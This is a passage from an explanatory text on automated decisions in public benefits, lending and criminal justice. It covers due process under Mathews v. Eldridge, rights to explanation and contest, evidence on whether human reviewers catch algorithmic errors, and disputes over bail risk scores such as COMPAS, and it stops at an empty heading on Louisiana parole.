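How much of this an American government owes depends largely on *Mathews v. Eldridge*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1976. George Eldridge had received disability benefits for chronic anxiety and back strain. The state agency wrote that his disability seemed to have ended. He replied that he had arthritis of the spine, not a strained back, but the agency stopped the payments anyway. He argued that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing first. The Court weighed three things:

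1. the private interest that the decision affects
2. the risk that the existing procedure gets it wrong, and how much an additional or different procedure would reduce that risk
3. the government's interest, including the cost and work of the extra procedure

Eldridge lost. Disability benefits, unlike the welfare payments in *Goldberg*, did not depend on financial need, and he would get back pay if he later won his benefits back. The decision to cut benefits rested mainly on medical reports, which a reviewer can judge on paper. Hearings before every cut would also be expensive, mostly because ineligible people would keep receiving money while they waited.

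The Court put no numbers on these factors, but an invented example shows how they interact. Suppose a hearing before the cut costs $400 and catches 80% of mistakes. It delays the cut by two months, so an ineligible claimant receives $1,800 that the state never recovers. Without a hearing, a wrongful cut costs the claimant $3,000 through debt and late fees, on top of the missing payments.

| Per case | Software wrong in 10% of cuts | Software wrong in 73% of cuts |
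|---|---|---|
| Harm the hearing prevents | 10% × 80% × $3,000 = $240 | 73% × 80% × $3,000 = $1,752 |
| Cost of the hearing | $400 | $400 |
| Payments to ineligible people | 90% × $1,800 = $1,620 | 27% × $1,800 = $486 |
| Total cost | $2,020 | $886 |

At a 10% error rate, the hearing costs far more than it saves. At 73%, the share of honest people among those flagged in the first benefits example, it saves about twice what it costs. The severity of the harm matters too. If Rosa has no savings and a wrongful cut would get her evicted, the harm might be $30,000, and a hearing would prevent $2,400 of it on average even at the 10% rate. This difference in severity is roughly why the Court treated welfare and disability benefits differently. An agency that has never measured its software's error rate can't do this calculation.

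Although Eldridge lost, he had more protection than many people have against automated cuts. Before the payments stopped, the agency gave him its provisional view and a summary of the evidence, and let him answer. Any representative he chose could read the whole file. The Court relied on these steps in deciding that he didn't also need a hearing. HMRC offered less protection in its first Child Benefit rollout, when it suspended payments before asking for evidence.

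### Citron: one challenge can fix many cases

Citron thinks the Mathews test gives the wrong result when software makes the decision. Suppose Rosa wants an expert to examine the program, and the examination would cost $60,000. That is more than she could lose, so a court that considers only her case will probably refuse. But if a faulty rule in the program wrongly cuts off 2,000 people a year, and each loses $3,000, the harm is $6 million a year. Even a 5% chance that the expert finds and fixes the fault is worth $300,000 in the first year.

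In an ordinary dispute, granting one person a hearing means paying for hearings for everyone else in the same position, whereas a computer program needs to be fixed only once to help every later claimant at almost no extra cost. Citron therefore wants courts to count the benefit to those later claimants. Her example is a child who abruptly loses Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes.

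According to Citron, programmers changed more than 900 rules while turning Colorado's benefits policies into code. The system also made caseworkers record whether a homeless applicant for food stamps was a "beggar", although no state or federal policy required this. An applicant who got too little couldn't tell whether a caseworker had entered a wrong fact or a programmer had written a wrong rule. The difference matters because she can correct a fact about herself, but a new rule should have gone through public consultation. Bellovin recounts in *Contestability* that the Arkansas Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that the state had not given proper notice of its new method for setting home-care hours.

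Citron's demands therefore go well beyond a hearing. Agencies should keep audit trails that record the facts and rules behind each step of a decision. They should normally publish the code, and they should test it on hypothetical cases written by independent experts. Citron expects hearing officers to trust the computer too much, so she wants agencies to train them about automation bias and require them to explain in detail any reliance on its output. She also opposes automating policies that call for discretion, a limit similar to the one in German law. So even she doesn't think a good appeals process makes every decision safe to delegate.

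### Vredenburgh: reasons people can use

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases her argument in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) on informed self-advocacy, her term for the ability to represent one's interests to decision-makers and to adjust one's behaviour to their rules. She thinks people have a strong claim to this ability in institutions they can't realistically avoid, including some private ones, because those institutions' power over them would otherwise be unfair and illegitimate.

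She asks for two kinds of explanation. The first gives the rule and the reasons for it, which Rosa needs to argue that walking 200 metres on a good day shows little about her ability to work. The second describes what people generally have to do to get a better result, which would help Ana apply for a loan again next year.

Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to argue that people need more than evidence from which to draw their own conclusions. Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them, though he was qualified. A friend told him he had scored "red" on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most applicants with the same evidence but no lawyer in the family would not have known they had anything to complain about. If employers had to justify using the test, those applicants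 could question the justification.

Explanations can be too detailed to understand or too simple to be useful, and tailoring them to each person is expensive. Vredenburgh thinks a general description of the rules is usually enough, along with free help from experts. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, averaged yearly income across fortnights, and anyone with irregular earnings could have spotted the flaw if they had known this.

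Explaining a decision is harder when the model is complicated. One technique is to build a simpler model with explicit rules and check how often its results match the original's. If they match 95% of the time, the rules lead to a different result for one person in twenty from the one they received. Those could easily be the unusual cases where an explanation matters most. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, doubts that automated systems can provide what people want from explanations, and would judge the systems by their outcomes.

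Cordasco and Véliz (2026) object that some decisions get worse if the decision-maker must give reliable reasons that others can check. They mean decisions whose criteria nobody can list in advance, such as, perhaps, a company's choice of which inventor to fund. They conclude that self-advocacy alone can't support a general right to explanation, though legality, fairness or trust may still require one. The objection hardly applies to Rosa's claim, because a statute sets the criteria for her benefit and the agency has to follow it.

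### From reasons to a correction

An explanation can be accurate and still leave someone unable to respond. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, gives the example of a person who is told "your risk score was 0.73" but cannot check it. Stewart proposes letting people rerun the system with different inputs. Rosa could then see whether she would have kept her benefit with a walking distance of 50 metres, and the agency wouldn't have to reveal its code.

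Stewart also surveyed 168 legal disputes over algorithms. Among the resolved cases, challengers without access to evidence won 1 of 11, and those with at least partial access won 101 of 109. The gap probably exaggerates the value of access. Stewart's search of regulators' actions included settlements above $50,000, consent decrees and formal findings, so it favoured successful cases. Stewart also counted challengers as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim, which people with strong cases can often do. Stewart acknowledges large selection effects and doesn't claim that access caused the wins.

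Six challengers with full access lost, all against online platforms that American law shields from liability. Evidence also achieves little if nobody corrects the error, as when a credit bureau admits a mistake but leaves the record unchanged.

In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue that Americans should have a right to challenge significant decisions by companies as well as governments. They consider the ability to challenge such decisions a core principle of the rule of law. American proposals at the time relied mostly on audits and impact assessments of whole systems, to which Kaminski and Urban would add an individual right modelled on due process.

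Kaminski and Urban show that such a right can take different forms. A law can set precise rules in advance or state a broad standard for others to interpret. It can provide only a procedure or also define when the challenger should win. Article 22 of the GDPR lets Ana contest the bank's refusal but doesn't specify how the bank must handle her challenge or what would entitle her to the loan. Kaminski and Urban also study the Fair Credit Billing Act, an American law that gives someone disputing a $90 credit card charge more precise rights than Ana has over an €8,000 loan. It sets deadlines for both sides and lets the customer withhold the disputed amount during the investigation.

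### Few people appeal

All these rights work only if people use them, and most don't. Statistics from Britain's Department for Work and Pensions have shown for years that claimants appeal fewer than one in ten initial decisions on Personal Independence Payment, the main disability benefit for adults of working age. Yet claimants win around two thirds of the appeals that reach a hearing.

The figures in *Mathews* show a similar pattern. Claimants who appealed after the agency had reconsidered and again denied their claims won up to 58.6% of the time, but these reversals amounted to only 3.3% of all denials. If both figures describe the same pool of claims, only about 6% of denials reached that stage. Appeals are even rarer in American health insurance.

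The high success rates don't prove that most people who stayed silent were right, since those with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. But people also stay silent for reasons unrelated to the strength of their case. Rosa has to understand the letter, meet a deadline and get medical evidence while she is ill and short of money. Yurrita and colleagues (2025) carried out 21 interviews about what people need to contest a decision, and list support as one of those needs. *Enslaving the Algorithm* (Edwards and Veale, 2018) criticises the right to an explanation because it puts the burden on the user, and notes that few people have ever used their existing right to see their data.

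Edwards and Veale add that the remedy often comes too late for the person who sought it. In Eldridge's time, a claimant who lost payments waited more than a year for a decision after a hearing. Eldridge's family lost their home to foreclosure in the meantime, and back pay would not have returned it. Justice William Brennan pointed out this loss in his dissent, adding that creditors had taken the family's furniture and that Eldridge, his wife and their children had to sleep in one bed.

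### Corrections that nobody has to request

Defenders of the view can reply that a correction doesn't have to start with the victim. An agency can delay every cut until an official has checked the file, whether or not the claimant writes in. HMRC's current practice of waiting a month for a reply is cheaper, but it doesn't protect people who don't open the letter.

Agencies can also check random samples of the decisions that nobody appealed. If 5% of cuts are wrong, a sample of 60 files has about a 95% chance of including at least one wrong cut. If the errors share a cause, the agency can then correct them in bulk, as HMRC did with its payroll check.

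These remedies bring the view close to Huq's, since they improve the system without requiring anyone to exercise a right. But individual challenges can reveal faults that samples miss. If a fault affects one claimant in 1,000, perhaps people with a rare illness, an agency needs a sample of about 3,000 files for the same 95% chance of including a case. The reviewer would then have to recognise the mistake, while the person with the illness may see it immediately. Lawfare argues that a challenge to one decision can uncover errors throughout a system. Other claimants benefit only if the agency searches for similar cases instead of just paying the person who complained.

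## Whether a human reviewer changes the outcome

An official who reads Rosa's file before her benefit stops can save her from having to appeal, but only if they notice that the software is wrong. Most of the laws described so far assume that reviewers do notice. Ben Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, checked that assumption against research on how people use algorithms. Of the 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policy texts he surveyed, 20 restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 does. Another 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. Green concluded that people can't reliably provide any of these kinds of oversight, and that requiring a reviewer makes flawed systems look safe.

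### Whether people notice a wrong output

Some of the evidence comes from Green's own experiments with Yiling Chen, reported in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*. They recruited members of the public through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks. One group of 1,156 estimated how likely American defendants were to miss their trial or be arrested again before it, and another group of 732 estimated how likely borrowers were to default. Each person judged 40 real cases and earned more for accurate estimates. Some saw only a short profile, while others also saw a statistical model's risk score in one of five formats.

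A prediction earned 1 minus the square of its error. Someone who put a defendant's risk at 30% got 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 if the defendant caused no trouble, and 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 if he did. In the defendant task, people averaged 0.750 without the model's risk score and 0.774 when they simply saw it, while the model alone averaged 0.803. The risk score helped, but people would have done better by copying it. They also couldn't tell when it was wrong. They relied on it more when it was more accurate in only one of the ten combinations of task and format.

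Trained staff at a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better. They decide which calls to investigate with the help of a score from 1 to 20 that estimates the risk to the children. For a time, a technical fault made the software display some wrong scores, though often the error was small. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied 11,802 calls from before and after the tool's introduction. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score, and about 30% of the others. Their suspicions were usually sound, as more than half of the investigated calls with scores that were too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others.

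Staff were less consistent in correcting scores that were too high. The highest-risk calls carried a label that meant staff needed a supervisor's approval to drop the case. Staff investigated 66% of all calls with this label and 57% of those given it by mistake.

The two studies' results probably differ in large part because the hotline staff had information that the model lacked. Green and Chen's participants saw the same facts as the model, plus the defendant's race and gender. The hotline staff had heard the call and could open the county's records, where the correct data still appeared. If the software wrongly counted zero earlier reports about a family, the staff could still see those reports. This doesn't show that they would have noticed a flaw in the model when its data were right.

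Even people with good information can follow a bad suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

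Few real products make mistakes that often. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 observations with help from a working AI model. The model was wrong in 120 of them, and in 12 of those the pathologists lost accuracy by adopting its mistake. The setting matters too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four had experts doing tasks that fitted their jobs, while many of the other studies used Mechanical Turk workers, who had little reason to check carefully.

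### Whether a person and a machine do better together

A reviewer could catch some errors and still make the process worse overall by rejecting correct outputs. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone, and both together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. In over 95% of the systems that combined people and AI, a person made the final decision.

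The result depended on who was better to begin with. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 over people alone. When the AI outperformed people, adding them made the result 0.54 worse than the AI alone. One set of experiments shows both patterns with the same design:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
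| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own judgment. If so, reviewers are least useful on tasks that the AI does better than they do, which are also the tasks an agency has the best reason to automate.

Those experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, before most research on today's language models. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises newer randomised trials with doctors. In one, access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In another, on managing patients' care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and didn't automatically outperform GPT-4 alone. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested workflows in which AI gave either the first or the second opinion.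 Both improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but again didn't automatically outperform the AI alone. GPT-4 is far behind current models, so its scores are mostly of historical interest. But if the earlier pattern holds, stronger models will make it harder for a doctor to improve on the AI's accuracy.

Trusting an AI too little can be as much of a problem as trusting it too much. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, in which an AI model outperformed 78% of them on one measure of accuracy. Seeing the model's output didn't improve the radiologists' average accuracy, because they gave it too little weight.

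### When disagreement adds errors

Suppose software refuses 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly, and an official reviews every refusal. The table compares four invented officials.

| Official | Wrong refusals reversed | Right refusals reversed | Override rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything | 0 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 0% | 100 |
| Reverses at random | 9 of 100 | 81 of 900 | 9% | 172 |
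| Reverses selectively | 63 of 100 | 27 of 900 | 9% | 64 |
| Reverses often | 60 of 100 | 240 of 900 | 30% | 280 |

The official who signs everything adds nothing, and the one who reverses often nearly triples the errors despite catching most of the software's mistakes. Let *e* be the share of refusals that are wrong, *h* the share of wrong refusals that the official reverses, and *f* the share of right refusals that the official reverses. Review reduces the number of errors only if

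*h* / *f* > (1 − *e*) / *e*.

When 10% of refusals are wrong, review corrects more errors than it introduces only if the official is more than nine times as likely to reverse a wrong refusal as a correct one. When 1% are wrong, the official must be more than 99 times as likely. When 73% are wrong, as with the flags in the first benefits example, even reversing refusals at random reduces errors. If a wrongful refusal is twice as bad as a wrongful payment, the ratio needed for review to do more good than harm halves.

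Rules that treat a reviewer's constant agreement with an algorithm as rubber-stamping face a dilemma, because making reviewers disagree more may just add mistakes. Like the EDPS, Green opposes using an algorithm that needs frequent human correction. In *Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2020) warn of an "empty cycle of oversight", in which agencies adopt algorithms to improve people's decisions and then ask the same people to correct the algorithms.

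The Allegheny fault suggests that a reviewer who rarely disagrees with a model can still be valuable, provided the reviewer can see the correct data. An agency with a good model may still feed it bad data one month, without knowing in advance which month.

### Whether oversight prevents discrimination

The EU's AI Act expects overseers to protect fundamental rights as well as accuracy. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether they do. First, 528 people solved sums and played a game in which they could repay a lender. These people became the applicants. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and earned money according to how well one of their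 chosen applicants had done.

About a third of the professionals had no AI. Another third got recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest got them from a "generic" model that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told users of the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were equally likely to follow either model. Without AI, they had somewhat favoured women. The fair model removed that preference, while the generic model turned it into discrimination against women. The fair model didn't remove bias over nationality, partly because the professionals still acted on their own preferences. Even when a model clearly graded one applicant higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, but this limited influence was enough to carry the generic model's bias into their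 choices.

People can also add bias to a model's output. In an earlier experiment that Green and Chen describe, when a score was higher than participants would have given on their own, it influenced their estimates 25.9% more strongly for Black defendants than for white ones.

### Why reviewers fail

Marek, who confirms refusals at Ana's bank, has ninety seconds per case, and critics have accused doctors at the American insurer Cigna of signing refusals in bulk. Lack of time can make review worse in some ways but not others. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 67 of 560 assessments, they dropped their initial answer and followed the AI. These switches corrected 29 mistakes but replaced 38 right answers with wrong ones. Time pressure didn't make wrong switches more frequent, but it made the resulting estimates less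 accurate.

The effort required to disagree also affects whether a reviewer does so. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work. If Marek can confirm a refusal with one click but must write a page to reverse it, the form encourages him to agree. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, adds that people defer more as an output becomes harder to verify.

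A score also changes how a reviewer thinks about the case. A reviewer who sees "12% risk of default" first may treat it as a starting point and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. The score can draw attention away from factors it leaves out. Green cites experiments in which judges, law students and laypeople gave risk more weight relative to other considerations after seeing a risk score.

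Reviewers may also have good personal reasons not to disagree with the software. If Marek approves a loan against its advice and the borrower defaults, the mistake is his, but if he wrongly refuses Ana, the bank may never find out. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the software.

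Reviewers' skills can also fade. The Allegheny staff had learned to judge calls before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether later recruits would do as well. Green cites a 1983 concern that automating part of a job can make the rest harder and cause workers' skills to deteriorate. A reviewer who has only confirmed scores may not know how to assess a claim without them.

The reviewer often takes the blame for a system that someone else chose. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time but blamed sloppy investigative work, and the detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. The officers should have investigated properly, but Green argues that the people who chose and sold the system bore more of the responsibility.

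### Designs that help

One promising design has reviewers judge the case before they see the output. In Green and Chen's defendant task, people who did this and then revised their estimate averaged 0.782. That closed about 60% of the gap between unaided people and the model, compared with 46% when people saw the score from the start. It also reduced the racial difference in the score's influence by 81.5%. Some of the improvement came from practice, because people's first estimates were better than those of participants who never saw any scores. But judging first doesn't fully protect against bad advice, since the tissue experts had their own answers and still switched to wrong ones more often than to right ones.

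The evidence that explaining an AI's output helps reviewers is weaker. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. According to *AI Consilium*, visual explanations didn't stop biased AI recommendations from lowering clinicians' accuracy. Training can reduce automation bias, but Green reports that it doesn't eliminate it.

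When Green and Chen told participants the outcome after every case, this feedback made their predictions less accurate, because many began predicting 0% or 100%. One borrower's default doesn't prove that a 20% risk estimate was wrong. Reviewers would probably learn more from results over hundreds of cases. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving reviewers data on their own performance and possible biases.

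Another option is to divide the cases. Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School, who led the study of 227 radiologists, proposes that AI read the scans it is confident about and clinicians handle the rest. Only three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed divided the work in advance, and their average gain was not statistically significant. For adverse decisions, this design would also fully delegate every refusal the AI is confident about, including the wrong ones.

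### How to tell whether review is real

The usual measure is the override rate, but it doesn't show how many errors remain. In the table of four officials, two reverse 9% of refusals, yet one leaves 64 errors and the other 172. A rate near zero over thousands of cases is still a reason to investigate, especially if the software is known to make mistakes. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) criticises organisations that use the phrase "human in the loop" to reassure people without evidence that the human has any effect. It proposes surveying reviewers about how often they override, and observing them at work.

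Seeded test cases are more informative. An agency takes old files whose right answer it has established, attaches wrong outputs to some, and mixes them all into the reviewer's normal work without affecting any real claimant. The share of wrong outputs that the reviewer reverses estimates *h*, and the test files with correct outputs provide an estimate of *f*. If Marek catches 30 of 50 planted errors, his true detection rate probably lies between about 46% and 74%. The mammogram experiment used a similar method. However, planting too many errors may make reviewers unusually alert, and they may learn to recognise the test files.

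An agency can also test whether seeing the software's output makes decisions better or worse by giving it to some reviewers, having others judge similar cases without it, and comparing the results. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) distinguishes experiments that randomize individual decisions from those that randomize decision-makers. Randomizing decision-makers is safer here, because a reviewer who has seen scores may judge later cases differently even without them, as Green and Chen's participants did.

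All these tests are easier when someone can establish the right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that this is often impossible when a reviewer is meant to protect fairness, as in hiring, because people disagree about what a fair decision would be. A panel of experienced recruiters could judge the same files independently, but comparing the reviewer's decisions with theirs would measure agreement with the panel rather than correctness.

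ZEW (2023), a German economic research institute, recommends testing human oversight and not relying on it if tests show it fails to prevent harm. Green would also require government agencies to publish such evidence and win public approval before they use an algorithm. For Ana's bank, a test could also settle whether Article 22 applies. If Marek catches only two of 50 planted errors, the bank can hardly claim that he meaningfully reviews its refusals, and Ana has a strong case that the article applies.

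## Bail, sentencing and parole: whether scores decide better than judges

American criminal courts are one of the few places where researchers can compare both people's predictions and risk scores with what happened, since a court usually learns whether a defendant it released came back for trial. Judges may see a score when they decide whether to release someone before trial, and sometimes at sentencing. Parole boards may see one when they consider early release. In almost every state the score is only advice, but in Louisiana, since August 2024, a score alone can rule out parole.

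### How a defendant gets a score

The Arnold Foundation, an American charity, created the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) for bail hearings. It uses nine facts about the defendant's age, current charge and record, and can be worked out by hand without interviewing the defendant. In the score for the risk of missing court, a case already pending, an earlier conviction and a missed hearing more than two years ago each add one point. A single missed hearing in the past two years adds two points, and more than one adds four.

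Suppose police arrest Dean, who has a case pending, an old conviction and one missed hearing last year. These add 1, 1 and 2 points, for a total of 4 out of 7, which a published table converts to 4 on a scale from 1 to 6. Similar sums estimate his risk of a new arrest and of a violent one. Each county writes its own grid for turning scores into recommendations, so Dean's 4 might lead to release with a reminder in one county and weekly check-ins in another.

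Courts and prisons have used COMPAS, a commercial product with a secret formula, for bail, sentencing and supervision. Its maker, Northpointe (now Equivant), combined criminal records with a questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether the defendant's parents had ever been in jail. The software compares the result with those of a reference group and gives a score from 1 to 10. An 8 means that the defendant ranked above roughly 70% of that group, but a busy judge could easily misread it as an 80% chance of reoffending.

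### What *State v. Loomis* allows

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge mentioned his high COMPAS scores when ruling out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis objected that he couldn't challenge a score whose formula was a trade secret.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use such scores. A judge may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. A judge may consider it when deciding whether an offender could safely stay in the community, but it can't be the determining factor, and the judge must give independent reasons for the sentence. Any report containing the score must also carry warnings that the formula is secret, that the score relies on data about groups, that no study has validated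 COMPAS in Wisconsin, that there is evidence of possible racial bias, and that COMPAS was made for prison and probation staff.

The ruling forbids full delegation, but a judge can easily comply with it. A judge swayed by a risk score of 8 will usually find independent reasons for the sentence in the same criminal record that produced the score. The warnings give judges reason to doubt the score but no guidance on how far to discount it. The court also thought it enough that Loomis could check his record and his questionnaire answers. But without the weights, he could not tell how much, if at all, a wrong answer had changed his score. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear his case in 2017.

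### Testing an algorithm against New York's judges

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained an algorithm on New York City bail cases from 2008 to 2013 and estimated how it would have done in the judges' place. State law allowed those judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, so the researchers mainly measured missed court dates.

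When a judge jails a defendant whom an algorithm would release, nobody can check whether the defendant would have missed court. Kleinberg and colleagues addressed this problem by using differences in leniency between judges, who received their cases more or less at random. In an invented example, a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 150 miss court, and the strict judge releases 800, of whom 120 miss court. The algorithm then jails the 100 it rates riskiest among the lenient judge's 900. If 60 of those 100 had missed court, 90 of the remaining 800 did. The algorithm has released as many people as the strict judge, but 30 fewer of them missed court. Their outcomes are known because the lenient judge actually released them all.

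The algorithm did better in this comparison on the real data. But the method only shows which additional defendants a lenient judge should have jailed. To estimate the effect of replacing every judge, the researchers had to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved much like released ones with similar records. On that assumption, the algorithm could have cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without more missed dates. It could have reduced racial disparities in jailing at the same time.

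These figures are too favourable to the algorithm if judges noticed real warning signs that the records lack. Some judges surely did, but judges' decisions overall don't suggest that they were particularly good at spotting risk. They released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released missed court.

### What judges do with a score

Courts that adopt a score nearly always let the judge make the final decision, so the benefit depends on when judges depart from the score. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. When overriding it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and most of them made override decisions that were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.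 These judges seem to have relied more on relevant facts that the algorithm lacked and overreacted less to striking events.

A court that could identify those judges might let only them override the scores. Identifying them would require years of outcomes for each judge, and a good record at one courthouse might not carry over to another.

Since 2002, Virginia judges have had risk scores when sentencing certain nonviolent offenders, partly to divert low-risk people from prison. Stevenson and Doleac found in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that high scores led to longer sentences and low scores to shorter ones, but they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges were lenient with young defendants, who scored as high-risk because of their age. Many people think a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old for the same theft. A judge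 who acts on that view will look like a poor predictor, even if they know the 19-year-old is more likely to steal again.

In the New York study, Kleinberg and colleagues tested whether other aims, such as avoiding violent crime, could explain the judges' apparent mistakes, and the algorithm still outperformed the judges. But no dataset records everything a judge may reasonably care about.

The best test of advice to judges is a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomised whether the judge saw the PSA in each case. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) analysed 1,891 cases in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. Seeing the PSA made little overall difference to the judge's decisions or to what defendants did afterwards. There were hints that it made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men rated as risky.

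*Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) used the same trial to compare the judge with the PSA. The PSA did not make the judge's use of cash bail more accurate, and following its recommendations automatically would have made the decisions worse. The recommendations also called for unnecessary cash bail more often for non-white defendants than for white ones.

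### Why the results conflict

The algorithm beat the judges in the New York study and lost to them in the Dane County study, but the two studies tested different things. Kleinberg and colleagues built a new model from hundreds of thousands of local cases, whereas the PSA used in Dane County adds up points for nine facts and works the same way across the country. Kleinberg and colleagues also held the number of people released constant, so they compared how well judges and software ranked defendants. The Dane County study compared actual recommendations, which depend on both the ranking and the county's grid, so a badly chosen threshold can lead to bad recommendations even when the ranking is good.

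The people also differed. If one judge in ten can improve on an algorithm, the results of a study in a single county may reflect the judges there more than judges in general.

Dressel and Farid (2018) raised further doubts about COMPAS in a much-cited study, *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*. They paid 400 people on Mechanical Turk to predict whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, would reoffend within two years, based on a short description of each defendant's age, sex, charge and record. The pooled guesses about each defendant were 67% accurate, compared with 65% for COMPAS. A formula using only age and the number of previous convictions was as accurate as COMPAS.

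That is damning for a product with a long questionnaire, but it doesn't show that judges can do without formulas, since the two-fact formula is itself a rather good one. The participants also learned the right answer after every case, which judges seldom do. *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) reproduced the result but found that people did worse than the algorithms when they got no such feedback or had more information about each defendant.

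The evidence suggests that a well-built local model can rank defendants better than most judges, but that doesn't mean the tools courts have bought will do so, or that judges who see a score will decide better.

### Two meanings of a fair score

In *Machine Bias* (2016), Angwin, Larson and colleagues at ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, examined COMPAS scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a medium or high score. Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, replied that a given score indicated about the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. Among defendants with medium or high scores, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended.

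Both were right about the numbers. An invented score shows how that can happen:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Arrested again | 40 | 30 |
| Rated high-risk | 50 | 25 |
| Rated high-risk and arrested again | 30 | 15 |
| Rated high-risk but not arrested again | 20 | 10 |
| Share of the high-risk who are arrested again | 30/50 = 60% | 15/25 = 60% |
| Share of those not arrested again who had a high-risk rating | 20/60 = 33% | 10/70 = 14% |

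A high-risk rating is equally reliable in both groups, which was Northpointe's point. Yet a harmless member of Group A is more than twice as likely to get one, which was ProPublica's. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, showed why this is hard to avoid. Let *p* be the share of a group who are arrested again, *v* the share of high-risk ratings that prove correct, and *m* the share of future arrests that the score misses. Then

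false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*).

If *p* differs between two groups, an imperfect score can't give them the same *v*, the same *m* and the same false positive rate. A court could equalise the false positive rates by using a higher threshold for Group A, but then it would release some members of Group A at a level of risk that keeps members of Group B in jail.

The formula also applies to a judge who sorts defendants into dangerous and safe, so returning the decision to a judge doesn't remove the conflict. A defendant who would have stayed out of trouble has good reason to care most about the last row of the table.

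The dispute also relies on arrest data, which depend on where police look, just as the fraud counts in the two benefits districts depended on where officials checked. If police watch Group A's neighbourhoods more closely, a rating that looks equally reliable for both groups overstates how dangerous Group A is.

### Louisiana lets a score refuse parole

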